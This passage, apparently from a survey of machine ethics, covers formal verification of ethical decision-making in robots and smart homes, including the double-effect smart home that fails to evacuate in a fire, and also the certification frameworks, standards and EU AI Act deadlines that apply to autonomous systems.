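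Dennis and colleagues also exported the model to PRISM, a probabilistic checker, to find out how often the rescue fails. The first human never falls, and the second falls with probability 0.71875. The robot in the model therefore always saves at least one human and saves both in about 28% of runs, whereas the physical robots saved at least one in 58% of runs and both in 9%. The team attributes the difference to the crude grid, in which the robot crosses any distance in one step, and to the behaviour of the humans, who move at random on the grid but headed steadily for the hole in the laboratory. Although the probability is exact for the grid, it would be a poor predictor of the real robot's performance.

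Another check tested the engine alone, without the grid. The environment offered four unnamed actions, each with any combination of four outcomes: a human in the hole, the robot in the hole, a human in a collision, and the robot in a collision. That gives 16 combinations for each action and 65,536 for all four. AJPF verified that if the engine selects an action that would put a human in the hole, every other action would too. It also verified that if the engine selects an action that would put the robot in the hole, every other action would either do the same or harm a human. These results cover far more cases than the grid does because they hold whatever the simulation predicts. They cannot show that anyone is safer, because that also depends on whether the predictions are right.

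Because the priorities are rigid, the engine cannot express a rule that lets a robot come slightly too close to a person to avoid its own destruction, and it evaluates an outcome the same way in every context. The proofs cover a rewritten engine, not the Python program that drove the e-pucks.

### Asimov's laws as a test code

The next version narrowed the gap between what was proved and what ran on the robot. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019), Bremner, Dennis and colleagues wrote the ethical decisions as explicit rules over beliefs, using a Python library they had built for the purpose. The same rules ran on the robot and, after automatic translation, in AJPF.

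Bremner and colleagues used Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, from his science fiction, as their code of ethics. A robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey humans unless this conflicts with the first law. It must protect itself unless this conflicts with the first two. Bremner and colleagues chose the laws because they wanted a simple code that readers would recognise, but they did not endorse them. The laws have well-known faults, such as giving no guidance when a robot can save only one of two people.

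The ethical layer sits between the part of the controller that proposes tasks, such as "go to object A", and the part that turns tasks into movements. It simulates each proposed task. If every task would leave the human too close to danger, a planner adds three more, each sending the robot to a point on the human's predicted path. Unlike Arkin's governor, which could only veto what the controller proposed, this layer can propose a rescue itself. It also logs its beliefs and comparisons so that people can later reconstruct its decisions.

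To choose between two tasks, the layer compares how far each leaves the human from danger. If they tie, it compares how well each carries out the human's order, and if they tie again, how far each leaves the robot from danger. Distances beyond a threshold, 1.5 metres in most of the trials, count as equally safe. Without the threshold, a few extra centimetres from an already distant danger would override an order.

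Bremner and colleagues ran the layer on a NAO, a small humanoid robot, with a second NAO playing the human. The arena contained a dangerous object and a safe one. When the robot's own target was the dangerous object, it went to the safe one instead, but it obeyed when the "human" ordered it to the dangerous object. When the "human" walked towards the danger, the robot moved to intercept. If it had been ordered to go elsewhere, it intercepted first and carried out the order afterwards. The simulation's walking times were inaccurate, so the robot sometimes arrived from the side instead of waiting on the path, but it revised its plan about once a second and still got there in time. Each result comes from one trial, which the team describes as representative of several.

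The robot stops the "human" without asking, because its simulation assumes that people do not know which objects are dangerous. That assumption would be wrong for someone who knows the risk and accepts it. Dennis and Fisher raised this problem in their 2018 survey, using the example of a support robot in a smoker's home. The robot might check that the smoker understands the dangers and then leave them alone. A robot that ranked tasks by distance from danger would have no reason to stop interfering.

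### Every ranking of two or three tasks

For the verification, the team replaced the simulation with an environment that returned every possible result of every comparison. Write H(*t*₁, *t*₂) if task *t*₁ leaves the human safer than *t*₂, O(*t*₁, *t*₂) if it carries out the order better, and R(*t*₁, *t*₂) if it leaves the robot safer. The three laws then become

□(chosen(*t*₁) ⇒ ¬H(*t*₂, *t*₁))

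□(chosen(*t*₁) ∧ O(*t*₂, *t*₁) ⇒ H(*t*₁, *t*₂))

□(chosen(*t*₁) ∧ R(*t*₂, *t*₁) ⇒ H(*t*₁, *t*₂) ∨ O(*t*₁, *t*₂)).

In the second formula, for example, the robot may choose the less obedient task only if it is safer for the human. These versions follow the paper's verbal explanations. Its printed formula for the first law compares the two tasks the wrong way round, and its formula for the third law swaps the human's danger with the robot's. The printed definition of a better task is also reversed, so it would favour leaving the human nearer to danger. The robot's behaviour suggests that the code was right and these are printing errors, but anyone who rebuilt the system from the printed formulas would get a dangerous robot.

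With two tasks, AJPF explored 1,192 states and verified each law in under a minute. With three tasks, the team gave up after a week because there were too many possible sets of answers. For two tasks, each of the three comparisons can favour either task or neither, each of the two tie-breakers (walking distance and waiting time) has two possible results, and the human may or may not be close to danger. This gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 216 sets of answers. Three tasks form three pairs, which raises the number to about 2.5 million.

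Many of those answers are inconsistent with each other. The environment could report that the first task is safer than the second, the second safer than the third, and the third safer than the first. No task is then best, so the robot chooses none. This does not violate any of the three formulas, which apply only once the robot has chosen something. The team therefore also checked whether the robot eventually chooses a task, and AJPF quickly found a circular counterexample.

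Bremner and colleagues then assumed that rankings are never circular. The assumption is reasonable because rankings based on distance cannot be circular, and the team suggests a monitor that would raise an alarm if the running robot encountered a circular ranking. The assumption made the search smaller, and AJPF verified that the robot always chooses a task. It also verified the three laws over 1,708,076 states, taking 64 to 76 hours per law.

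The search did not cover the decision that the robot faced in the rescue trials, where it chose among five tasks: two objects and three interception points. The team considers three tasks enough because the planner adds three, but the planner adds them to those the controller has already proposed. A general argument might extend the result from three tasks to five, since the robot chooses by comparing pairs.

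### The smart home that would not evacuate

All these proofs take the code of ethics as given. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* by Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) treats the choice of a moral theory as mainly a question for moral philosophy, and examines how engineers can make sure that a machine follows the theory society has chosen. Under this division of labour, the people affected approve the rules and the engineers verify the program. Two of those engineers came to doubt that this was enough because of a smart home that stayed put during a fire.

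The home ran on Juno, which Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues introduced in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (2021). Juno builds on HERA, a program that can judge actions by any of several ethical theories. A HERA model lists the available actions, the background facts and the possible consequences, with a rule for when each consequence occurs and a number for how good or bad it is. Juno puts HERA inside an agent that repeatedly observes its surroundings, adjusts the model to the context, uses HERA to determine which actions are permissible and carries one out. Adjusting the model can change the value of a consequence. For example, being able to see has a positive value in the evening but no value at night.

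The choice of theory changes what the home does. Suppose noisy children are disturbing a parent who wants to watch television. The utilitarian version switches on the games console to keep them quiet, because this gives the best total. The Kantian version, which may not use anybody merely as a means, refuses, because the children do not benefit from the parent's television. If the parent wants to wrap Christmas presents, the children do benefit, and it switches the console on. For both versions, Dennis and colleagues verified

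□(**B** fire ⇒ ◇**D** evacuate),

where **D** means that the agent has attempted the action.

They did not report this result for a third theory, the principle of double effect, which comes from Catholic theology and concerns actions with both good and bad consequences. In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (2019), Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel applied it to two familiar cases. The principle permits diverting a runaway tram from five people even though it will kill one person on the other track, because that death is a side effect. It forbids pushing a man in front of the tram to stop it, because his death is then the means of saving the five.

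Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics*, describe what happened when the home followed this principle. There is a fire, and it is dark. The home can turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both or do neither. People can see if the lights are on or it is day. They leave if they can see and the home attempts an evacuation. They are safe if they leave or if there is no danger. Having the lights on scores −1, because it uses electricity, and people being safe scores 10. The intended consequence of turning on the lights is that the lights are on, and that of attempting an evacuation is that people leave.

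Each of these statements looks reasonable, but the home did not turn on the lights and evacuate, which was the obvious thing to do. Dennis and Fisher trace the failure to the condition that no bad consequence may be the means to a good one. Without the lights, people could not see, leave or be safe. Using electricity (−1) is therefore a bad consequence that is the means to a good one, safety (10), and the principle forbids it for the same reason that it forbids pushing the man. The sizes of the scores make no difference, so using one unit of electricity would block the evacuation even if safety scored a million.

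### Running all five conditions

The principle has five conditions, and the published model is small enough to check them all by hand. The model is a simplified version of the one the home ran on, and it leaves out that fire causes danger in the house. The check needs this link, which Dennis's talk includes. Anything without a listed score counts as 0. The table gives the results for turning on the lights and evacuating.

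| Condition | Published model | Cost moved to electricity | Safety also intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The actions are not bad in themselves | holds | holds | holds |
| 2. No intended consequence is bad | fails (lights on, −1) | holds | holds |
| 3. Some intended consequence is good | fails | fails | holds (safety, 10) |
| 4. No bad consequence is a means to a good one | fails | holds | holds |
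| 5. The total is positive | holds (9) | holds (9) | holds (9) |

The published model fails the second and third conditions as well as the fourth. It fails the second because having the lights on is an intended consequence with a negative score. It fails the third because the only good consequence is that people are safe, which the model doesn't mark as intended. The other options fail the fifth condition, since evacuating in the dark and doing nothing each total 0, and turning on the lights alone totals −1. When no action is permissible, Juno does nothing.

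Dennis and Fisher were leaning towards a repair that treats the use of electricity as a separate consequence of having the lights on. The lights then score 0 and the electricity scores −1. Using electricity does not help anybody to see, so it is no longer a means to safety. The repair satisfies the second and fourth conditions, but the third still fails because both intended consequences (lights on and people leaving) score 0. In the published model, the repaired home would still not evacuate its residents in a fire. It would not evacuate them by day either, when the lights are irrelevant, because the only intended consequence would be people leaving, which scores 0.

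One more change, adding safety to the intended consequences of an evacuation, satisfies all five conditions if the second is read as worded. The wording requires every intended consequence to score at least 0, but the printed formula requires a score above 0, so having the lights on would fail it in every version. The team probably meant the wording, because the stricter formula would make the third condition almost redundant.

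The 2021 paper had already made both changes in a different example. It scored electricity separately from the lights. It also had Juno use the system's overall goals, such as safety, to work out what each action was meant to achieve, because the team had found that users could not easily specify this by hand.

Dennis's talk gives a fuller model in which leaving the house also scores −1. Moving the negative score for the lights would not be enough in that model, because leaving would itself be an intended bad consequence and a means to safety. In the 2021 case study, the score for leaving changes to 0 during a fire, which avoids the problem as long as the home detects the fire and updates the model.

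### Is approval by the people affected enough?

Some researchers argue that a special advantage of explicit rules is that stakeholders can read them and confirm that the rules match their values. A program that then follows the rules would be correct by construction, with nothing left to verify. Dennis and Fisher offer the smart home as a counterexample. Many people would have approved its model without noticing that it traps them in a fire, especially people without practice in tracing the logical consequences of such systems. The table strengthens this case, because Dennis and Fisher have worked in the field for years and a repair that seemed right to them still leaves the published model failing another condition.

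Dennis and Fisher say that a team cannot always ask stakeholders more carefully about their values, for example if a system learns those values while it runs. They suggest that such a system could test itself again after each change and raise a flag if the new values produced strange results in standard situations. Stakeholders' approval of the values would also not be enough in the smart home example. The residents' values are not mistaken, and asking them again about the value of electricity would produce the same model, so they need to see what the model does in a fire.

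Dennis and Fisher divide the properties worth proving into two classes. Proofs of the first class show that the program implements the ethical theory correctly, usually by showing that it always picks the option the theory ranks least bad. The checks on four unnamed actions and on Asimov's laws are of this kind. Proofs of the second class show that the rules are the right ones, by fixing a situation, agreeing on the correct action and checking that the system takes it.

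The smart home shows why both classes of test are necessary. Its program would have passed any test in the first class, because double effect does forbid the evacuation. A test in the second class, that a fire always leads to an evacuation attempt, would have exposed the problem and produced a counterexample showing that it happens in the dark. This test is easy to agree on, since nobody thinks the home should ignore a fire. People disagree about cases like the runaway tram, so somebody has to decide whose answer counts before a test in the second class can be written for them.

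Researchers can also introduce errors when they turn an ethical theory into logic. *Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics* (Limarga, Song and colleagues, 2024) proposes general tests for such errors. One test is that a theory that judges by results alone must give the same verdict on any two plans with the same end result. The paper's example is another fire, in which a robot can put out the fire, evacuate the employees and call the fire brigade in any order. People are injured unless it evacuates them first, and the building suffers more damage unless it puts out the fire first. One of the paper's principles permits a plan only if it leaves no harm that another plan would have avoided. When injuries and damage both count as harms, this principle permits no plan, because every order causes a harm that a different order avoids.

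An engineer who programmed that principle into a robot would have to decide what the robot does when no plan is permissible. Juno's answer is to do nothing, which is a bad choice in a fire. A ranking avoids this problem because some option is always at least as good as the rest. Winfield's engine allows a rescue even when it cannot save everybody, whereas a strict reading of Asimov's first law would rule out every option.

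### Judging whole plans

HERA evaluates one choice at a time, but robots usually carry out plans with many steps. A step that looks bad alone may be needed for a later benefit, and a harmless step, like the grid robot's move to the far corner, may make a later harm unavoidable. Lindner and colleagues therefore defined several ethical principles for entire plans and determined how hard it is, in the worst case, to compute whether a plan is permissible.

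| Principle | What the check must consider | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology: no action is bad in itself | each action once | polynomial time |
| Do no harm: the plan causes no avoidable harm | every way of leaving out some of the actions | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | every way of deleting some of the effects | co-NP-complete |
| Utilitarianism: no reachable result is better | every state that any plan could reach | PSPACE-complete |
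| Asimov's first law: no plan would have avoided the harm | every alternative plan | PSPACE-complete |

Polynomial-time checks remain feasible as plans get longer. For a co-NP-complete problem, every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case, and a plan with 20 actions has about a million subsets of actions that could be left out. PSPACE-complete problems are thought to be harder still. The two principles in that group are as hard to check as planning itself, because checking them requires working out what every other plan could have achieved.

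Double effect is hard to check because of its fourth condition, the one the smart home failed. To find out whether something was a means to an end, HERA removes it from the model and tests whether the end still happens. This can give the wrong answer when there is a backup. Suppose the smart home had two lamps, each with a utility of −1. If both are on, people could still see after losing either one, so neither counts as a means to their safety. The fourth condition would then allow the home to evacuate with two lamps on but not with one.

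Lindner and colleagues discuss a similar case in which an electric light and a candle both make the room bright. Deleting the brightness from one changes nothing, so the check has to delete both. But deleting every occurrence doesn't always work. If a plan presses a switch twice, removing both presses leaves the light as it was, while removing one changes it. The check therefore has to try every combination of deletions. This is quick for a home with two actions, but a robot that has to judge a long plan by double effect before each move could run out of time to act.

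## Certifying autonomous systems, 2018–2026

The teams that verified these aircraft, robots and smart homes wrote their own requirements and decided when a proof was good enough. A manufacturer that wants to put such a system into a hospital or a home may have to convince a regulator.

Regulations are the rules, policies and laws that an acknowledged authority sets to keep systems safe. To judge whether a system complies with them, regulators usually turn to standards, in which a panel of experts explains how to demonstrate compliance. In civil aviation, for example, developers normally get airborne software approved by following the standard DO-178C. Its 2011 supplement, DO-333, explains how to use formal methods for this purpose. IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, also recommends formal methods at all but the lowest safety levels. Developers of ordinary safety-critical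 software can therefore already use proofs to support an application for approval.

Applicants often present their evidence as an assurance case, an organised argument that the system is acceptable for its intended use. Fisher, Collins and colleagues (2018) point out in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* that the resulting certificate means the system legally counts as "safe enough" and the risk of using it is acceptable, but does not guarantee safety.

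### Hazards that nobody has listed

The usual method of certification is to list what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how harmful each hazard is, and show how the design deals with it. In their 2020 certification framework, Fisher and colleagues identify three assumptions behind this method: the list of hazards is finite, somebody can write it in advance, and it stays the same for the life of the system.

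An underground train on a closed track comes fairly close to meeting these assumptions. Nuremberg had run driverless trains for over a decade by 2020, with more than 99% punctuality and no accidents.

A care robot in a private home breaks all three assumptions. Rooms, visitors, pets and habits combine in more ways than anybody can list, and users will ask for things that the designer did not foresee. The robot may also learn a new behaviour after delivery, which someone then has to check against the regulations. They must either take the robot out of service or check it while it works, which requires much faster methods. Fisher and colleagues expect that regulators will hold back such robots in all but the most static surroundings if they keep the three assumptions.

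The wording of standards is another obstacle. Experts write them in ordinary language, but a model checker needs formulas. In 2020, Fisher and colleagues considered it hopeless to expect existing translation programs to produce a clean and complete specification from existing standards. An engineer could also derive a model of the system's behaviour from logs of its operation. But a proof about that model would cover only the recorded behaviour, so it would have the same weakness as testing.

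### Reactions, rules and principles

The framework sorts an autonomous system's decisions into three layers. The reactions layer handles fast, low-level control, as an autopilot does. The rules layer applies explicit rules, such as the Rules of the Air, in normal situations. The principles layer handles situations that the rules do not cover or where following them would be wrong. It weighs abstract principles, often in order of priority, much as a pilot uses airmanship. The layers describe kinds of decision, and the software does not have to be divided the same way.

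Ethan, the aircraft program that ranks its emergency plans, fits this scheme well, with its ordinary plans in the rules layer and its ethical policy in the principles layer. A robot vacuum cleaner needs only a trivial principles layer, because it can switch itself off whenever something unusual happens. An automated trading system could in theory reason about whether to suspend its strategy in a crash, but Fisher and colleagues doubt that it would have time.

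A personal assistant program needs all three. Its rules should stop it from sharing the user's health records without authorisation. Fisher and colleagues argue that it should still be allowed to override privacy law and call an ambulance if it suspects the user is unconscious.

They also compare five ways of checking a system and how far researchers had applied each one to each layer by 2020.

| Method | Reactions | Rules | Principles |
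|---|---|---|---|
| Model checking | needs coarse models or special techniques for continuous motion | widely used | used on BDI agents, including ones with ethical rules |
| Theorem proving: a person builds a proof and a computer checks it | used, notably on NASA's aerospace systems | widely used | rare |
| Static analysis: a tool scans the code for common faults without running it | needs tools that handle continuous physics | the main use | needs tools that follow complex reasoning |
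| Runtime verification: a monitor compares the running system with a formula | used | widely used | monitors for norms, ethical governors |
| Testing | common | common | no proposals known to Fisher and colleagues |

The table suggests a reason to put as much as possible into the rules layer, where every method works. But a rule about consent, such as "Ask before washing a patient", may not cover every case. If the patient is unconscious and no rule mentions this, the decision falls to the principles layer. That layer exists for cases nobody thought of, but fewer methods apply there. A designer can add an exception for unconscious patients to the rules, but only after somebody has thought of the case.

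Some failures, such as a robot injecting a patient who refused, are unacceptable even if a monitor reports them immediately. Fisher and colleagues therefore advise against relying on runtime verification for the most critical safety requirements.

In their framework, Fisher and colleagues call a system reliable if it makes good decisions in all situations, but they explicitly leave aside what a good decision is, because their contribution is technical. They return to the question only as a challenge for regulators, who would have to get governments, manufacturers and civil society to agree on which behaviour is clearly ethical, clearly unethical or in dispute.

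### What a regulator would have to write down

Regulations for human operators can leave a great deal unsaid, as with the unwritten limits that pilots observe. For software, Fisher and colleagues want regulators to state four things explicitly:

- the regulations that the system must obey;
- the overall results that people expect from it, such as an airspace without conflicts;
- what would be bad, including things so obvious that no rule for humans mentions them;
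- how busy the system will be.

A robot can satisfy some rules by never moving, just as an air traffic control program can prevent conflicts by grounding every aircraft. To rule this out, the regulator has to specify how much traffic the program must handle and how long an aircraft may wait for clearance. For a rule about consent, the regulator would likewise have to specify how many patients a hospital robot must attend to and how soon.

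Every level of the system needs its own stated requirements, because engineers verify the parts separately and then combine the results. The team that checks a robot's speech recogniser, for example, needs a requirement specific to that component in addition to any for the whole robot.

### Starting from the human licence

Fisher and colleagues suggest a four-step process for finding requirements that nobody has written down. If a system will do a job for which people need a licence, its developers should look at what people are tested on to get the licence and work out how to test the same things in software.

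Simulation can assess the physical skills an autonomous system needs for a licence, such as the fine adjustments needed to land an aircraft. Knowledge is harder to assess. Written exams work for people because their memory is limited and they have to reason, but a program could store all the answers without being able to use any of them. Assessors should therefore put the program in situations where it needs the knowledge to act correctly, or prove that it always acts correctly. If the licence covers ethical judgement and the program reasons with explicit ethical rules, they should verify those rules. Otherwise, they should test it in scenarios designed to raise ethical problems.

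The example of ethical judgement is a drone about to crash. Its human operator should understand that it is better to cross a virtual fence into an empty area, and tell air traffic control, than to stay outside it and come down among people.

Human pilots have abilities that nobody tests, such as knowing that passengers need time to fasten their seat belts and recognising a bad noise they have never heard before. Developers have to list these abilities and decide which ones the software needs. Some requirements for humans do not apply to software. An examiner may worry that a pilot is impulsive or takes criticism badly, but does not need to worry about this in a program.

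On laws and justified exceptions, the developers ask which rules matter most, when the system may break one, how it will recognise such a situation, and what it should do then.

Engineers designed cockpit interfaces for human pilots, who have hands, limited reaction speeds and common sense. A pilot would notice if a wing came off, so there is no sensor for it. Fisher and colleagues cite a flight on which an engine exploded and set off many seemingly unrelated alerts. The pilot worked out what had happened and landed safely. If software replaces the pilot, developers can keep the existing interface, add to it or build a new one.

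Fisher and colleagues recommend scenario tests for any system whose ethical reasoning is not explicit, but their survey of methods found no proposals for testing the principles layer. Assessors would have to invent these tests and keep the scenarios secret, because a program could otherwise learn the right response to each one.

### An illustration: a robot that takes blood

Nursing is a good test of the process because nurses learn to obtain consent as well as to use a needle. The table below applies the four steps to a hypothetical robot that draws blood samples. The requirements are illustrative and do not come from a nursing syllabus.

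| Requirement | Step | What could assess it |
|---|---|---|
| Insert the needle without injuring the patient | Licensing: physical skill | Simulation, then physical trials |
| Explain the procedure and its risks so that the patient understands | Licensing: knowledge | Scenario tests with people; a proof can show only that the explanation comes before the question |
| Never start without a yes | Licensing: regulations | Proof about the decision program |
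| Stop if the patient says no halfway through | Licensing: regulations | Proof that the program decides to stop; simulation of how fast the arm withdraws |
| Avoid pressing a patient who has refused | Licensing: ethics | Proof of a limit on repeated requests; scenario tests for tone and wording |
| Notice that a patient says yes but pulls the arm away | Untested human ability | Scenario tests |
| Notice that a patient is too confused to decide | Untested human ability | Scenario tests |
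| Know when the law allows treatment without consent | Laws and exceptions | Proof, if the exceptions are written as rules; otherwise scenario tests |
| Record consent on a form designed for a nurse to fill in | Interface | Scenario tests of the old form or a new one |

The third requirement is the easiest to state as a formula. With **I** for intention and **B** for belief, as before, it becomes

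□(**I** insert_needle ⇒ **B** consent).

A model checker could prove this about the decision program. Whether the robot's belief that the patient consents is true depends on the requirements about pulling away and confusion, and the table lists only scenario tests for those.

Scenario tests are weaker evidence for a robot than for a nurse. An examiner who watches a nursing student handle ten patients well can reasonably expect the student to cope with an eleventh, because people tend to fail in familiar ways. A robot's speech recogniser might understand all ten patients and fail on the next because of an accent or an oxygen mask. Assessors testing a robot would need many more patients, chosen to differ in ways that affect the machine's performance.

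### Noticing when a certificate no longer applies

A robot that passes every test may still drift out of the conditions under which it passed. Parts wear out, software changes, and the hospital opens a ward for patients whom the tests never included. In their 2018 paper, Fisher, Collins and colleagues propose that the system monitor this itself, checking whether it is still within the bounds of its certificate and taking precautions if it is about to leave them. They call this self-certification, which is slightly misleading because the system does not issue itself a new certificate.

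In their design, a BDI agent makes the decisions and consults four models. The safety model contains the limits and assumptions from the original certification. The self model describes the system's parts and how they should behave. For instance, if a sensor that should report 20 times a second reports only 10 times, the agent can conclude that the sensor is faulty. The task model lists the jobs to be done, and the interaction model describes how the system must deal with people.

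The worked example is a drone that must send its status to the user at least once a second:

□◇≤1 send(status, user).

In the self model, the antenna is working if and only if the drone can send to and receive from the user. When the antenna is damaged, a monitor infers that the drone can no longer send and that the requirement must therefore fail, and alerts the agent. The agent then looks for another way to carry on safely and, if there is none, makes an emergency landing.

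The monitor's conclusion does not follow from the statement in the self model. If the antenna is not working, the drone cannot both send and receive, but it may still be able to send. Fisher, Collins and colleagues mention that the damage might affect only receiving, in which case the drone still meets the requirement. The agent can resolve this afterwards, so the result here is a false alarm. A self model with separate entries for sending and receiving would avoid it.

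The proposal helps mainly with the third assumption, that hazards never change. Engineers write the monitors by hand from the original safety documents, so a hazard that nobody listed will have no monitor. A new kind of patient would trigger an alert only if someone had recorded which patients the certificate covers.

Consent would belong in the interaction model, the only model that Fisher, Collins and colleagues think is infeasible to verify formally. They suggest testing it and studying how users respond. Formal verification can still cover the agent's rule for acting on an answer, as in the blood-sample formula, but not the conversation that produces the answer.

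Their paper also describes PACT, a scale of autonomy widely used in aerospace. One of its levels has two versions. In the "consent" version, the system chooses an action and performs it if the human approves. In the "exception" version, it performs the action unless the human objects. If the human says nothing, the system acts only in the second version. An operator supervising a drone may accept that, but a robot nurse that worked this way would take blood from any patient who didn't answer. In both versions, the human is the machine's operator, who may not be the person it acts on.

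### Recipes for engineers and questions for inspectors

Luckcuck approached the problem from the engineer's side, in the collection of methods first posted in 2020. It contains five "recipes", each for a different part of an autonomous system:

1. Write the top-level decisions as a symbolic program and verify them.
2. Put a governor between any machine-learning component and the rest of the system.
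3. Turn the claims in the safety documents into monitors that can block unsafe actions.
4. Check that the tasks in a mission fit together.
5. Set "logical barriers", limits on what the system may choose even though it is able to.

The first recipe covers ethical choices, with Ethan as the example. The others could also help with consent. In the fourth, an engineer writes down what must be true before each task and what will be true after it. If "take the sample" requires consent and no earlier task obtains it, the engineer can see that the mission is faulty before anyone builds the robot. The fifth recipe explicitly allows barriers for legal and ethical reasons as well as for safety.

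The second recipe deals with uncertain perceptions. Luckcuck's example is a driverless car whose camera system keeps switching between "pedestrian" and "bicycle" because someone is pushing a bicycle across the road. A governor could make the car slow down and prepare to stop if the classification has not stabilised within a set time. A care robot could likewise wait if its speech recogniser kept switching between "yes" and "no". The governor would not help if the recogniser gave a wrong answer with high confidence.

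Luckcuck also takes the licence analogy further than Fisher and colleagues do. Engineers could express the skills in a driving test as formulas, prove that the car's program satisfies them, and then monitor whether the car still does on the road. If it stopped satisfying them, the authorities could revoke its licence.

Representatives of the Office for Nuclear Regulation, which oversees Britain's civil nuclear industry, co-authored a set of principles for robots in hazardous places. Under these principles, autonomous components should be as transparent and verifiable as possible. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) builds on them with a design that lets an inspector question a robot about its rules.

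In one example, a robot patrols a store of radioactive waste and must keep a set distance from the drums. An inspector asks why it cannot go to a certain point. The robot simulates following the instruction without moving, finds that its plan is blocked, and answers that its map shows a drum too close to that point. The design had not yet been built, and each question tests only one instruction, whereas a model checker covers every run. But the inspector knows where the drums are. If that drum were missing from the map, the robot would accept the instruction, and the inspector would discover a false belief that a proof about the program could not reveal.

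*Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models In Human-Agent Collectives* (2023) applies model checking to teams of people and drones, again with certification in mind. In one of its dilemmas, a drone above a full football stadium has a few seconds of battery left. It can crash into the crowd, or climb above 500 feet and risk hitting a small passenger aircraft. The article uses counterexamples to explain to engineers why the model rules out an action. It presents the results only as a step towards certification evidence, and notes that researchers had used model checking to certify safety but had done little on ethics.

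### The 2026 assessment

In June 2024, 30 researchers and practitioners met in the Netherlands to discuss how to make autonomous systems reliable. Their report, *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), describes existing standards as still poorly suited to systems that learn, adapt and work in open surroundings. According to the report, the systems that engineers can certify with confidence mostly work within tight limits, such as robots in closed factories and warehouses.

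One of its eleven case studies is similar to the nursing example. DAISY is a prototype that helps with triage in hospital emergency departments. It collects vital signs and reported symptoms, applies rules that clinicians wrote, and suggests possible diagnoses and tests. A clinician makes the final decision. DAISY's designers chose explicit rules so that others could examine and verify its reasoning. They had not evaluated it with real patients, and Farrell and colleagues list regulatory acceptance among the open problems.

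They also point to a difficulty that the blood-sample table would create for any regulator. The robot's assessors would have proofs for some requirements, simulations for others and scenario tests for the rest, and nobody has a settled way to combine such results into one argument. It is unclear how much confidence each result adds, or even whether two methods have checked the same property. For example, a proof that the robot acts only when it believes the patient has consented and a test in which it heard 98 out of 100 refusals do not together establish how often it will respect a refusal. That also depends on why it missed the other two and how often such patients turn up.

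Farrell and colleagues aim to close these gaps in stages, with templates for presenting evidence within ten years and reusable patterns for assurance cases within ten to twenty. They place broad regulatory acceptance more than twenty years away. These are goals rather than forecasts, and the timetable is long because progress is slow among regulators and institutions as well as in the technology. No published case is known in which a regulator accepted a formal proof about an agent's ethical choices as certification evidence.

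### Standards for ethical robots

Standards bodies had begun to address ethics before the 2020 framework. In 2016 the British Standards Institution published BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots. It extends ordinary hazard analysis to "ethical hazards", which are potential sources of harm to psychological, societal or environmental well-being, such as loss of trust in a robot. Designers are supposed to identify these hazards and remove them or reduce the risk to an acceptable level. By 2020 the International Organization for Standardization had not adopted the guide.

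The engineering association IEEE started a larger series in 2016. Each draft has a number beginning with P, which disappears when the standard is finished. Several of the drafts that Fisher and colleagues list bear on consent:

| Project | Subject |
|---|---|
| P7000 | a process for dealing with ethical concerns during design |
| P7001 | measurable, testable levels of transparency |
| P7002 | a process for protecting personal data |
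| P7008 | "nudges", open or hidden suggestions meant to influence behaviour |
| P7009 | fail-safe design |

All of these were still in development in 2020. In 2026, Farrell and colleagues list IEEE 7009 as finished and an addition, P7009.1, as in development.

P7000 and BS 8611 mainly concern how people should design a system, so a developer could follow either carefully and still have nothing for a model checker to check. Evidence of compliance would be records of meetings, hazard lists and design changes. P7001 comes closer to what formal verification needs, because a tester can measure whether a robot reaches a given level of transparency. A robot could obtain a clear "yes" from every patient by steering them towards it, a problem that P7008 covers and the blood-sample formula does not.

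### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act has been in force since August 2024. As adopted, it requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to complete a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before putting the system on the market. For most stand-alone systems, the provider carries out the check itself. If the AI is part of a product such as a medical device, the check becomes part of the assessment already required for that product by law, which often involves an independent body. The Act does not require a formal proof, although a provider could include one in its technical documentation.

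Regulators call it self-certification when a provider checks its own system. This is not certification as defined earlier, because no independent body makes the decision. Fisher, Collins and colleagues borrowed the term for robots that monitor themselves.

The EU AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley (*Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). Another law firm, Orrick, puts the new deadlines in 2027 and 2028 (*EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

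| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed areas such as employment, education and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The National Law Review warns companies not to read the delay as a general pause, because other parts of the Act still apply. Existing product safety law also applies to robots in the meantime.

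The assessment of a care robot depends largely on what kind of product it is. Fisher and colleagues found that authorities variously treated home robots as industrial robots, medical devices or ordinary electrical goods. The amendment may add to these differences. *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), a guide by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, lists a special case for machinery and a new relief mechanism for particular sectors. Two robots with the same program for asking consent could face different assessments because one of them also measures blood pressure.

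## Consent as a requirement to verify, from 2022

In 2022 Singh argued that moral dilemmas with no good option, such as an aircraft deciding where to crash or a robot deciding whom to save, are a poor guide to building responsible agents. Singh draws on the legal scholar Barbara Fried, who listed what makes the runaway tram and similar cases artificial: an individual makes a single choice, the result follows almost at once, everybody knows the result in advance, and nobody has to apply the same reasoning to many other cases. Real agents act under uncertainty and have to trade off risks over the long run.

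Singh's alternative starts from agents' dealings with other parties. Suppose a software agent helps its user, Alice, share pictures, and one of them also shows her friend Bob, so posting it affects his privacy. A ranking of disasters is little help in deciding whether to post it, but Bob can settle the matter by saying yes or no. Singh proposes that, ideally, anyone whom an action might harm should consent to it, and that consent should therefore be a foundation for responsible agents. According to Singh, AI researchers had until then treated consent as a label, with no way to represent what it means or reason about it.

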